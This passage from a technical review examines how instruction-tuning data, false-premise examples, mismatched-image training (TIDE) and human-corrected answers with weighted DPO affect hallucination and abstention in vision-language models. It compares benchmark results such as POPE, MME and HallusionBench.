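POPE's three sets of questions differ in the absent objects they include. The random set uses any object, the popular set uses common ones, and the adversarial set uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as Liu and colleagues report them.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Random minus adversarial |
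|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (14B) | 89.6 | 85.5 | 80.9 | 8.7 |
| InstructBLIP (14B) | 87.7 | 77.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA (7B) | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.1 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 87.3 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 3.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 beats LLaVA by 11 to 14 points, but it also has a better connector and takes larger images, so we can't attribute all of the gain to the new data. InstructBLIP scores lower than BLIP-2 despite extra training on 13 datasets, but the two versions use different language models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either. It is hard to conclude from these numbers that multitask data reliably reduces hallucination.

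Vision-Flan's advantage over LLaVA-1.5 is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues list a POPE score of 85.9 for their first-stage model and 83.6 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. But the three scores that Liu and colleagues published for that LLaVA-1.5 model also average 85.9. The apparent lead may come entirely from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

### Human labels, task variety or short answers?

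Three things could explain why multitask data helps in the cases where it does. Human labels may contain fewer errors than GPT-4's text. Varied tasks may make it harder for the model to answer from language habits, such as assuming that a kitchen contains a fridge. Short answers also leave less room for error.

Task variety is the best-tested factor. In one experiment, Vision-Flan kept the training set at about 100,000 examples and compared 10 tasks with all 187. The POPE score rose from 81.0 to 83.3. With 200,000 examples, going from 20 tasks to 187 raised POPE only from 83.4 to 83.6, though it raised MME from 897.3 to 1373.5. All the examples came from the human-labelled collection, so a change from machine-written to human labels cannot explain the gains. Xu and colleagues conclude that variety significantly improves performance, which the MME scores support better than the POPE scores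 do.

Even the gain at 100,000 examples may not mean that the model relies less on language habits. Adding tasks also changes the mix of answer formats, and a collection of 10 tasks may contain few questions whose answer is "No". In another Vision-Flan ablation, the model scored 51.9 on POPE before instruction tuning. Training only the connector raised this to 83.3, and training the language model as well raised it to 85.9, so most of the improvement came without changing the language model. The connector may have started to pass on more useful visual information, or it may only have made the model more likely to give the expected kind of reply.

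The gap between random and adversarial questions in the table is a more direct, though rough, check. A model that guesses based on which objects usually appear together should do worst on the adversarial set. The gap is half as large for LLaVA-1.5 as for LLaVA, which fits the explanation, but it is largest for InstructBLIP, possibly because its language model stayed frozen and so kept any biases it already had.

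MultiInstruct offers evidence that training can strengthen such habits. Training OFA on 832 text-only tasks lowered its accuracy on visual entailment from 41.86% to 14.86% and made the words in its input attend less to the image. This shows the harm of leaving images out, but not whether 187 visual tasks protect a model better than 20.

The evidence for human labels is weaker than it appears. Xu and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of LLaVA's GPT-4-written data, up to all 158,000 examples. With more of this data, the models answered "Yes" more often about objects that were not there, and hallucination on POPE increased. But these examples also cover fewer kinds of task than the human-labelled ones, have longer answers, and rarely call for a "No". Any of these differences could explain the increase in hallucination.

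None of these studies isolated the effect of answer length, but shorter answers are a plausible explanation for gains in truthfulness. If each statement in a description has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a description with 20 statements is entirely true only 36% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-statement reply. A model could therefore go from mostly flawed replies to mostly correct ones by saying less, without getting better at recognizing what is in an image.

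POPE can't detect this effect because every reply is a single word. The second stage of Vision-Flan training made the model's replies much longer, yet its POPE score went from 85.9 to 86.1. This suggests that the training didn't hurt accuracy on yes/no questions, but POPE doesn't measure accuracy in the longer replies. Liu and colleagues likewise noticed that LLaVA-1.5 could name an object's attribute correctly when asked about it directly and still get it wrong in a detailed description of the whole image.

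To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to vary the factors behind them independently. For instance, they could write short and long answers containing the same facts for one set of images and tasks, then make versions with human labels and with GPT-4 labels. They would also have to count errors per statement and check how much of each image the replies cover.

### How machine-written data can teach hallucination

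GPT-4 worked only from captions and object positions, so it could add plausible details that the image does not show, and instruction tuning passes such errors on to the model being trained. According to *DAMA* (2025), a paper on preference training, two earlier projects, LRV-Instruction and HalluciDoctor, identified this kind of noise as a cause of hallucination and cleaned the data to remove it.

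The training data can also encourage a model to answer "Yes" by habit. Liu and colleagues attribute this habit in the original LLaVA to the lack of yes/no questions in its training. The obvious remedy is to add examples whose answer is "No".

Even a correct demonstration can teach guessing if it names details, such as a distant badge, that the model cannot see. In an experiment that supports this account, Liu and colleagues kept the LLaVA-1.5 data but raised the image resolution from 336 to 448 pixels a side, and they report that hallucination in detailed descriptions fell significantly. They infer that a model can tolerate a few errors in its training data but learns to hallucinate when the data includes too many details it cannot see.

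If they are right, replacing GPT-4 with careful human annotators would solve only part of the problem, because people also describe such details. But the supporting evidence is weak. On POPE's adversarial questions, the higher resolution raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score only from 84.5 to 85.0.

*Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) points out another weakness, which is that the language model can sometimes produce the demonstrated answer from the question alone, in which case training rewards it for ignoring the image. The paper proposes training the model to generate the instruction from the image, in addition to the response, because it can't predict what a person would ask about a photograph without using the photograph.

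### What about abstention?

Human-labelled datasets may not fix the shortage of refusals that Bai and colleagues report in instruction data. Vision-Flan includes tasks that require the model to identify car brands such as "Toyota". This training should help when the badge is clearly visible but the model can't match it to a brand. If every training example has a brand as its answer, however, the training could make the model more likely to guess when a suitcase hides the badge.

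LLaVA-1.5 nevertheless abstains fairly often when the prompt tells it how. VizWiz consists of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, some of which do not contain the answer. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to respond "Unanswerable" when the information is insufficient. The model's success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%, although its training mixture did not include VizWiz. Its ability to follow format instructions had carried over to a format it had not been trained on. Without a false-abstention rate, though, it is unclear how much of the increase came from judging the images better.

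### Does training on images improve truthfulness in text?

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) claim in *Sight Beyond Text* that visual instruction tuning makes the underlying language model more truthful even on questions without images. They trained six language models with the LLaVA procedure, using 80,000 of its GPT-4-written examples. Some runs updated all of the language model's parameters, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They then removed the image encoder and the connector and tested the language models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table shows the scores on mc2, a multiple-choice version of the test.

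| Language model | Before | After full tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.1% | 35.8% | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.0% | 35.8% | – |
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 34.6% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 34.2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |

In the headline result, LLaMA2 with LoRA gained 7.1 points and passed LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. But LLaMA2-chat remained ahead on the free-response version of TruthfulQA, at 43.3% against 37.9%. The average change across all ten runs in the table is −0.2 points. Vicuna lost 11.2 points under full tuning and ended with the same score as LLaMA, the model its developers had started from. The new training seems to have erased whatever Vicuna's earlier instruction tuning had added. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does little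 for models that are already instruction-tuned, which now means nearly every model people use.

The images also seem to matter less than the paper's title implies. Training on only the text of the same examples produced most of the benefit, and adding the pictures gained another 2.5 points on average. One simple explanation is that a raw language model does better on TruthfulQA after practice at answering questions in complete, sensible prose.

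Truthfulness in text also did not go together with truthfulness about images. LLaMA2 with LoRA, which gained the most on TruthfulQA, scored between 50.4 and 50.8 on the three parts of POPE. These scores are probably accuracies, in which case always answering "Yes" would have done about as well. The fully tuned Vicuna, which lost the most on TruthfulQA, had the best POPE scores of the six vision-language models the team tested, from 66.5 to 76.5.

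More recent results offer only indirect evidence on the claim. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) tests a method that concentrates training on the examples and words for which the image matters most. The method raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's TruthfulQA score only from 45.86 to 46.01. This compares two vision-language models, so it doesn't show how visual training changed the original language model. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), on medical models, found that leaving text-only data out of the training mixture worsened performance on text-only tasks. Neither result confirms the gain that Tu and colleagues reported, and *Aloe-Vision* gives a reason to expect worse text performance unless the mixture includes text-only data.

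### Newer work on mixture, quality and scale

Recent training recipes tend to change many things at once. According to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*, models such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 combine better instruction data with finer image resolution and task-specific mixtures. It was already hard to tell how much the data contributed to LLaVA-1.5's results, and these combined changes make it harder for newer models. Studies that train one model on several versions of a dataset are more informative.

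*MedHallTune* (2025) compares medical training data with and without an automatic check by GPT-4o for inconsistent annotations. Models trained on the checked data did better, and the paper concludes that learning to detect hallucination is sensitive to annotation noise. Both versions of the data came from the same source, so this is better evidence that correct labels matter than the Vision-Flan comparison. However, it comes from one specialised field, where a wrong annotation may be harder for a model to discount.

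Results differ on whether more training data helps. *MedHallTune* reports further gains as the training set grows from 25% to 100% of the data. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's POPE score didn't fall when they used a random half of the training mixture, and stayed steady at 30%. The type of data may explain the difference. Half of the 665,000 general examples probably gives a model enough practice with yes/no questions about everyday objects for POPE, whereas each additional medical example may show an error the model hasn't seen.

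*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained models on one narrow task after another. After training on counting, the models most prone to forgetting gave strongly biased output even when the prompt asked for an ordinary caption, though they could still identify the object. Training them next on medical questions largely undid the damage. Narrow training can therefore distort a model's answers without destroying its ability to perceive, and mixing tasks may help mainly by preventing one answer format from dominating.

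*Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) tested answer format more directly in video models, comparing direct "Yes" or "No" answers, answers with step-by-step reasoning, and a mixture of the two. The mixture gave better hallucination scores than reasoning alone, and adding the reasoning examples reduced the model's bias towards "Yes" or "No". This suggests that brevity is not the main protection against error, since adding longer answers helped.

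Other researchers alter images to try to keep models from relying on language habits. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) describes a training set of 1,719 original images and 5,051 altered versions, with some questions asked about both. Because the right answer changes with the picture, a model that relies on the wording alone must get the question wrong for at least one version.

*DreamRealm* (2026) suggests that such alterations have to target the model's own weaknesses. Its ablation uses Qwen3.5-9B, a much stronger model than any in the early studies. Further training on the original images alone lowered the score on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, and training on images edited without regard to the model's weaknesses also left it below its starting point. Edits aimed at errors the model had made improved five of seven measures over the unguided edits. Adding edits aimed at likely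 errors that had not yet appeared improved all seven over the observed errors alone. With that full set, even ordinary supervised training beat the starting model on every measure. For a model already trained on many kinds of tasks, examples of its own mistakes seem to help more than another set of general examples.

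## Can examples teach a model to reject false premises?

If a user asks what the dog beside the car is doing, and the garage photograph contains no dog, the right response is to say there is no dog. This is true for every model, however much it knows, because the right response depends only on the question and the photograph. Researchers can therefore write such responses once and train any model on them. Models trained this way do learn to say "No" more often, but some may learn to recognise the wording of trick questions instead of checking the image.

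### How LRV-Instruction makes its negative examples

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, the best-known early training set of this kind. The team, which is not the one behind LLaVA, had GPT-4 write about 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task. GPT-4 again saw no images. For most examples, it worked from the captions and coordinates in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that typically have 21 captioned regions each.

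To get positive examples, the team gave GPT-4 the list of regions and ten of the tasks, and asked it for 20 instructions with answers of fewer than 30 words. They set the limit because longer machine-written answers tend to include details that the image doesn't support.

To get negative examples, they gave GPT-4 the same kind of list but asked for six "misleading instructions", each with an explanation of what was wrong with it. The model learns to give that explanation as its response. Some of these instructions mention something that isn't in the image, such as a hot air balloon. Others mention a real object but get its attributes wrong, for example by saying that a woman is wearing blue pants when she isn't.

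A third kind changes facts in the captions of charts and news photographs. One chart shows cumulative COVID-19 cases in Japan from April to October 2020. GPT-4 altered the caption to describe influenza cases in France from March to October, then turned it into a yes/no question. The target response is "No." followed by the original caption, which trains the model to correct the false premise as well as deny it.

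Ten annotators checked a sample of 500 examples and found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the responses acceptable. The negative examples can be wrong because GPT-4 worked only from the captions. If no caption mentioned the birds in the sky, GPT-4 could propose birds as an absent object, and a model trained on that example would learn to deny birds that are visible.

### The ratio of positive to negative examples

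Liu and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of positive and negative examples and asked them yes/no questions from their own evaluation set. A model trained only on positive examples got fewer than 10% of the negative questions right. With two positive examples for every negative one, accuracy was 95% on positive questions and between 50% and 60% on negative ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy was 92% on positive questions and over 80% on negative ones. With two negative examples for every positive one, positive accuracy fell to 87% and negative accuracy stayed in the eighties. A model trained only on negative examples got 10% of the positive questions right.

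The two extremes show that training can make a model habitually say "No" as easily as "Yes". The model trained on the balanced mixture did better than either habit could. But the evaluation questions came from the same GPT-4 prompts as the training data, so a model could also have done well by learning how GPT-4 words misleading questions.

Results on tests from other sources are more convincing. The team trained two long-outdated models, MiniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl. They trained only the connector in MiniGPT4, but used LoRA in mPLUG-Owl and replaced the LLaVA data in its original training mixture with LRV-Instruction. The table shows accuracy on MME's yes/no questions. The last column gives $d'$, with "No" as the response to detect. Tong and colleagues used this measure of discrimination on HumbleBench.

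| Model | Positive questions | Negative questions | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4, original | 53% | 54% | 0.18 |
| MiniGPT4, after training | 58% | 68% | 0.67 |
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 62% | 55% | 0.43 |
| mPLUG-Owl, after training | 69% | 78% | 1.27 |

Both models improved on both kinds of question, so they became better at telling them apart rather than just saying "No" more often. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on GQA, a set of ordinary answerable questions about photographs, also rose from 41% to 64%. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) names the negative examples as a key reason why LRV-Instruction reduces hallucination. That is plausible, but the positive examples changed too. Liu and colleagues credit the greater variety of tasks for the gains on positive questions, and that variety may also have helped on the negative ones.

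On POPE, the gain depended on how plausible the absent object was. The trained mPLUG-Owl was right 86% of the time when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only 65% of the time on the adversarial questions, where the absent objects were plausible ones, such as a fridge in a kitchen. Its F1 score on the adversarial questions was 0.73. If half of them concern absent objects, the two figures imply that the model still said "Yes" to roughly two thirds of the questions about absent objects.

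Wrong attributes and altered facts were also harder than absent objects. GPT-4 graded accuracy out of 10, using captions or reference answers. The trained model scored 8.90 on instructions about absent objects, 6.50 on wrong attributes and 6.25 on altered knowledge, while the original mPLUG-Owl scored 4.20, 2.46 and 2.57. Liu and colleagues think that spotting a wrong attribute takes finer perception and that future models need a stronger image encoder, which more examples of denial wouldn't provide.

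### Recognising the question instead of checking the image

One draft instruction in the LRV-Instruction evaluation set told the model to observe a beautiful rainbow-coloured sign reading "Le Louvre" and added, "You won't miss it!" The team rewrote it as a plain question. A person could probably guess without seeing the image that the original was a trick, and a model trained on thousands of misleading instructions written by GPT-4 may pick up much subtler cues. The text-only probe's success on MM-UPD shows how strong such cues can be.

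Ordinary training does little to discourage this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the lowest loss that a model can reach by using the image with the lowest loss it can reach from the question alone. The difference is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{question only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{image and question}} = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V) = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

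$Q$ is the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the right response. $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the response, so $I(A;V\mid Q)$ is the information that the image adds once the model has the question. If the question's wording nearly always reveals whether to reject the premise, the image adds almost nothing to that decision, and a model can ignore it with almost no penalty. This is plausible, because across the ten domains that the team studied, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image.

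Balancing the number of positive and negative examples doesn't solve this, because the two groups can still differ in style. Matched examples help more, and the table shows a made-up set of them with two questions and two photographs.

| Question | Garage with a black car | Kitchen with a red kettle |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the car? | Black. | The photo does not show a car. |
| What colour is the kettle? | The photo does not show a kettle. | Red. |

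Each question has an answer for one photograph and none for the other, so its wording gives no clue about whether to answer. Neither photograph gives a clue on its own either. A model that ignores the image can do no better than assign a probability of one half to each of a question's two responses, for a loss of 0.693 per example. A model that compares the question with the image can reduce the loss to nearly zero.

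However, matching removes only the shortcuts it balances. A model could pass this test by recognising that one picture shows a garage and the other a kitchen. CertainlyUncertain's edited pairs avoid that problem but may contain visible artefacts.

### Training on the same question with the wrong image

Ahmed and colleagues directly tested the idea of matched images. They call an answer a "mirage" if it treats a blank or unrelated image as the one the question is about. Their method, TIDE, uses 3,000 questions on subjects from chest X-rays to scanned documents and pairs each question with four images. With the right image, the model learns to answer. The other three are a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. With these, the model learns to say that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

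These examples only partly overlap with false premises. A question about the white structures that form an X assumes that the image contains such structures, and a wrong image usually doesn't. But LRV-Instruction puts a single false detail in a question that otherwise fits the photograph, which is often harder to notice than a mismatched image.

TIDE has an earlier stage that trains the connector to match each question with its own images from among five candidates. On its own, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The team also gives a theorem about the benefits of such a contrast, but it is about a different loss from the one they used in this stage. The four-version training seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. On the development questions, it brought the mirage rate to 6.1% by itself, compared with 6.0% for one run of both stages.

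The most useful experiment retrained the same small set of added parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different kinds of examples. The first three columns of numbers give the mirage rate for each kind of invalid image, and the last two cover questions with the right image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
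| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Right images, some questions unanswerable | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| LRV-Instruction | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% | 54.0% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training only on right images removed most of the model's existing caution. Every example rewarded an answer, so the model answered nearly everything, and its accuracy on valid questions went up. Developers who fine-tune a model on a clean set of questions and answers could easily cause the same damage without noticing, because they usually measure accuracy.

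Adding blank images to the training data taught the model only to recognise a black rectangle. It declined to answer every time the image was blank, but still answered over 90% of the questions about wrong images. This is a clear case of shortcut learning, and testing the model only on blank images would not have revealed it.

The row for unanswerable questions shows the effect of ordinary refusal data, which pairs the right image with questions it cannot answer and uses the same refusal wording as TIDE. The model trained on this data had a higher mirage rate than the original model for all three kinds of invalid image, and so did the model trained on LRV-Instruction. A model that had learned to check premises against the image seems unlikely to answer 82% of questions about a black image. However, the LRV-Instruction result comes from a single training run, and that dataset wasn't designed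 for blank or wrong images. A fair comparison would also test both models on questions that contain false details about the right photograph.

The choice of wrong images mattered little. Replacing the two deliberately chosen kinds with randomly picked images changed the mirage rate on the same-domain test from 17.0% to 16.2%, although accuracy on valid questions fell by 3.4 points. Using one refusal sentence for all three kinds of invalid image worked as well as using two. Developers can therefore make such data easily by shuffling the images in any set of answerable questions.

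### What the model gives up

On separate test questions, the full method lowered the mirage rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. The original rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%, and the final rates from 2.9% to 18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark with invalid images that the team built in a different way, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged. When they left one domain out of training, the mirage rate fell in that domain too.

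But the models also abstained more often on valid questions. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average false-abstention rate rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of InternVL3-8B reached 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from the original model's 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the fewest mirages had the highest false-abstention rates.

That pattern could mean that the models got better at comparing image and question, or just that they became readier to decline. To help separate these, we can estimate a rough $d'$ from the four-run averages, counting every reply that isn't a mirage as a correct detection. It rises from 1.3 to 3.7 for blank images and from 2.7 to 2.9 for wrong images from another domain, but falls from 2.3 to 1.7 for wrong images from the same domain, where the model has to look closely. The mirage rate on those same-domain images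 did drop, from 37.5% to 24.4%, but a greater readiness to decline could account for the whole drop.

These last figures are uncertain. The judge, a language model that reads captions of the images, labels more replies as mirages than people do. The two human annotators also disagreed on 46 of the 140 same-domain cases they labelled, so some of the remaining "mirages" may be replies to questions that the wrong image could reasonably seem to answer. Still, another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. Making the model less likely to begin a refusal, with no further training, cut one run's false-abstention rate from 29.2% to 10.0% and left the mirage rate at 10.3%. After this kind of adjustment, two runs that had looked quite different performed almost alike. Much of the variation between runs apparently comes from differences in how readily the model refuses.

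A prompt can also change how often a model abstains. Telling the original model to abstain when appropriate gave a mirage rate of 7.0% with 38.0% false abstention, while one run of TIDE had 6.0% with 29.2%. Training did better here, but by a smaller margin than in the headline results. It also made the model less sensitive to prompting. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised that of another TIDE run only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

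None of this carried over to ordinary hallucination. On HallusionBench, the trained model's accuracy was 56.7% and the original's 56.2%, a difference within sampling error. Learning to spot mismatched pictures apparently doesn't help a model read matching ones accurately. The hidden badge in the garage falls between these two skills, since the photograph shows the right car but not the detail needed to answer. There is one hint that the training might help in such cases. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, the abstention rate of the model with only the four-version training rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. Abstaining would be sensible if the blur removed the answer, but the model may just have learned to distrust pictures that look odd.

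### Newer false-premise training

More recently, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to cover a wider range of false premises in *Judge Before Answer*. Their automated pipeline sorts false premises into three main types and 13 subtypes by the ability a model needs to detect them. They report that current models struggle with questions containing these premises and that training with their framework significantly improves recognition. Sorting by ability seems useful because, in LRV-Instruction, one overall score would have hidden the difference between absent objects and wrong attributes.

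A different problem arises when models reason at length before they answer. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was asked to locate a magazine in a picture that contained only a folded newspaper. Its reasoning first mentioned "a newspaper or a large magazine", but once it began looking for something to locate, it dropped that doubt, treated the newspaper as the magazine and gave its position. A training example that shows only the final "There is no magazine" does not directly correct the step where the reasoning went wrong. Preference training can at least contrast the denial with the mistaken answer, and *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) includes false premises among the cases it uses to build such pairs.

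## How does a model learn from corrected answers?

The model answers first, a person or a stronger model corrects the false parts, and training then contrasts the original answer with the corrected one. The examples therefore contain mistakes that this model makes, whereas researchers can write false-premise examples without knowing anything about the model they will train.

Suppose a model describes the garage photograph as "A man loads a suitcase into a red car", but the car is black. An annotator could write a better description from scratch, but it would probably also differ from the model's in length, vocabulary and choice of details, and the model could learn any of those differences. If the annotator changes only "red" to "black", the model has little to learn from the edit besides the correct colour.

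### Repairing only the false parts

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected corrections of this kind for Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. They used about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction dataset and some that GPT-4 wrote to ask for detailed descriptions. Muffin answered the prompts, and human annotators rewrote the false segments of its answers. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 rewritten segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5% and attributes for 10.0%.

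Before this, annotators usually ranked whole responses. If one description gets the colour of the car wrong and another invents a dog, they may disagree about which is better. Even if they agree, the winner is still false, so the ranking doesn't tell the model what a correct description would be. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

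$Y_p$ is the part of the difference between responses that people care about, such as truth. $Y_s$ covers superficial patterns that accompany preferred responses, such as certain words, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. If annotators correct only the errors, nearly all of the difference should be $Y_p$, but some $Y_s$ may remain. For example, if annotators tend to fix a mention of a dog that isn't in the image by deleting it, the corrected responses will also be shorter, and the model can lower its loss by writing less.

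### Giving the repaired words more weight

Standard DPO scores a response by adding up the logarithms of all its token probabilities, so a two-token repair in a long description may make up only a small part of the score. Yu and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right], \qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$$

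Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of tokens in the corrected segments, and bars denote the number of tokens in a set. The weight $\gamma$ is the number of times each corrected token counts, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5.

In a ten-token response with two corrected tokens, $N$ is $8 + 5\times 2 = 18$, so the corrected tokens account for 10/18 of the score, or about 56%, compared with 20% under equal weights. The weighted scores then go into the usual DPO loss. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 processors.

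### What changed in Muffin's answers

The table compares Muffin with the finished model. For the human evaluation, annotators marked the errors in 50 image descriptions and 96 answers to MMHal-Bench questions.

| Measure | Muffin | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| Object HalBench, share of mentioned objects that are invented | 24.5% | 7.5% |
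| Human evaluation, responses with an object error | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| Human evaluation, responses with a position error | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| Human evaluation, responses with a number error | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Human evaluation, responses with any error | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-Bench, conversation score | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description score | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning score | 97.7 | 91.6 |

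The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in the share of responses with an object error, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of responses with any error fell by about 26% in relative terms, and more than half still contained an error.

The improvement on Object HalBench is much larger, probably because it is a narrower test. It checks long descriptions for everyday objects on a fixed list, while the human annotators could mark any false statement and mostly judged answers to questions.

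The trained model might also have made fewer errors by saying less. Shorter descriptions alone wouldn't reduce the share of mentioned objects that were invented, unless the model dropped mainly the doubtful ones. None of these measures counts what a description leaves out. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as the trained model, and Muffin's score for detailed description fell after training. The evidence on helpfulness is mixed, though, because that score comes from only 30 questions and a separate score for informativeness on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

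Yu and colleagues also checked whether the model still inferred objects from the type of scene, such as a person from a street. They chose ten common objects for each of four scenes and measured how often models hallucinated them, both across all images and in images of that scene. On average, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 9.2 points higher in the matching scene, while the trained model's was only 1.7 points higher. They conclude that the model learned from the corrections where to stop generalising.

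However, the trained model hallucinated these objects far less often everywhere. Its average rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, a relative increase of a little over 40% for both. The scene may well influence the trained model as strongly as before, with fewer errors overall. Results for Muffin before training would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

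### How much did the corrections contribute?

The corrections were one of several changes to the training. Before using them, Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on VQAv2, the collection of short-answer questions that had already helped LLaVA-1.5. They also stopped cropping training images at random. Cropping is a common way to add variety, but it can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions, which teaches the model to describe something it can't see. The next table separates the effects of these changes.

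| Version | Object errors, human evaluation | Any error, human evaluation | Responses with errors, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| VQAv2 training without corrections | 34.3% | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| Full recipe with standard DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| Full recipe with weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Full recipe with cropping | 18.5% | 59.6% | 54.2% |

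Training on VQAv2, a set of ordinary human-labelled questions and answers, lowered the overall error rate by 9.6 points, and the corrections lowered it by another 9.6. The version without corrections probably didn't use cropping either, since it scores 80.0 on VQAv2, the same as the full model, compared with 77.1 with cropping. If so, the first 9.6 points include any benefit from removing cropping.

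By contrast, VQAv2 training left object errors almost unchanged, while the corrections reduced them by more than a third. Object errors were also the most common kind in the correction data, so the model seems to have improved most where annotators had corrected it most often.

The benefit of the weighting is less certain. Errors appeared in 57.5% of responses with standard DPO and 55.5% with weighted DPO, a difference of three responses out of 146. The two versions had the same rate of object errors, and standard DPO made fewer errors about numbers (11.6% against 14.4%). Giving corrected tokens more weight makes sense, but this experiment is too small to show that it matters much. The effect of cropping is about as hard to judge, because the version with cropping made more errors overall but fewer about objects.

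Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. With 200 corrections, Muffin's hallucination rate was about as low as with roughly ten times as many ranked pairs. They attribute this to the corrections' clearer labels and more direct feedback. But the ranked responses presumably came from a different model, so Muffin may have learned little from comparisons between mistakes that it wouldn't make.

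Another of their results is also consistent with the idea that corrections work best on the model that made the mistakes. When they used the corrections of Muffin's answers to train the original LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin. However, the two models differ in other ways, and Muffin's figure includes the VQAv2 training.

### When better answers make a model worse

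Training a model to imitate a stronger one, instead of training it on corrections, can increase its errors. When Yu and colleagues had the model imitate 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before. The share of responses with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate.

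In the human evaluation, 45.9% of GPT-4V's own responses contained an error. The trained model's error rate rose well above that, so copied errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to give as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to detect as much in the image. The LLaVA-1.5 team gave a similar explanation for why higher image resolution reduced hallucination. A minimal repair is safer because most of the response keeps the model's original level of detail.

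Even a corrected answer can depend on details the model can't make out. If the model can't read the badge on a car, changing "Toyota" to "Honda" may only teach it to guess "Honda" more often. The correction "a car whose badge I cannot read" would teach it to say when it can't read a badge, but an annotator who can read the badge has little reason to write that.

### Why DPO can fail to teach a correction

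Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, identify a further obstacle in DPO. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, and off-policy otherwise. Muffin's original answers are on-policy for Muffin, but a person's corrected version may be off-policy because it can contain words that Muffin would be very unlikely to generate at that point.

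Their argument starts from the objective behind DPO, which is to raise the expected reward without moving far from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

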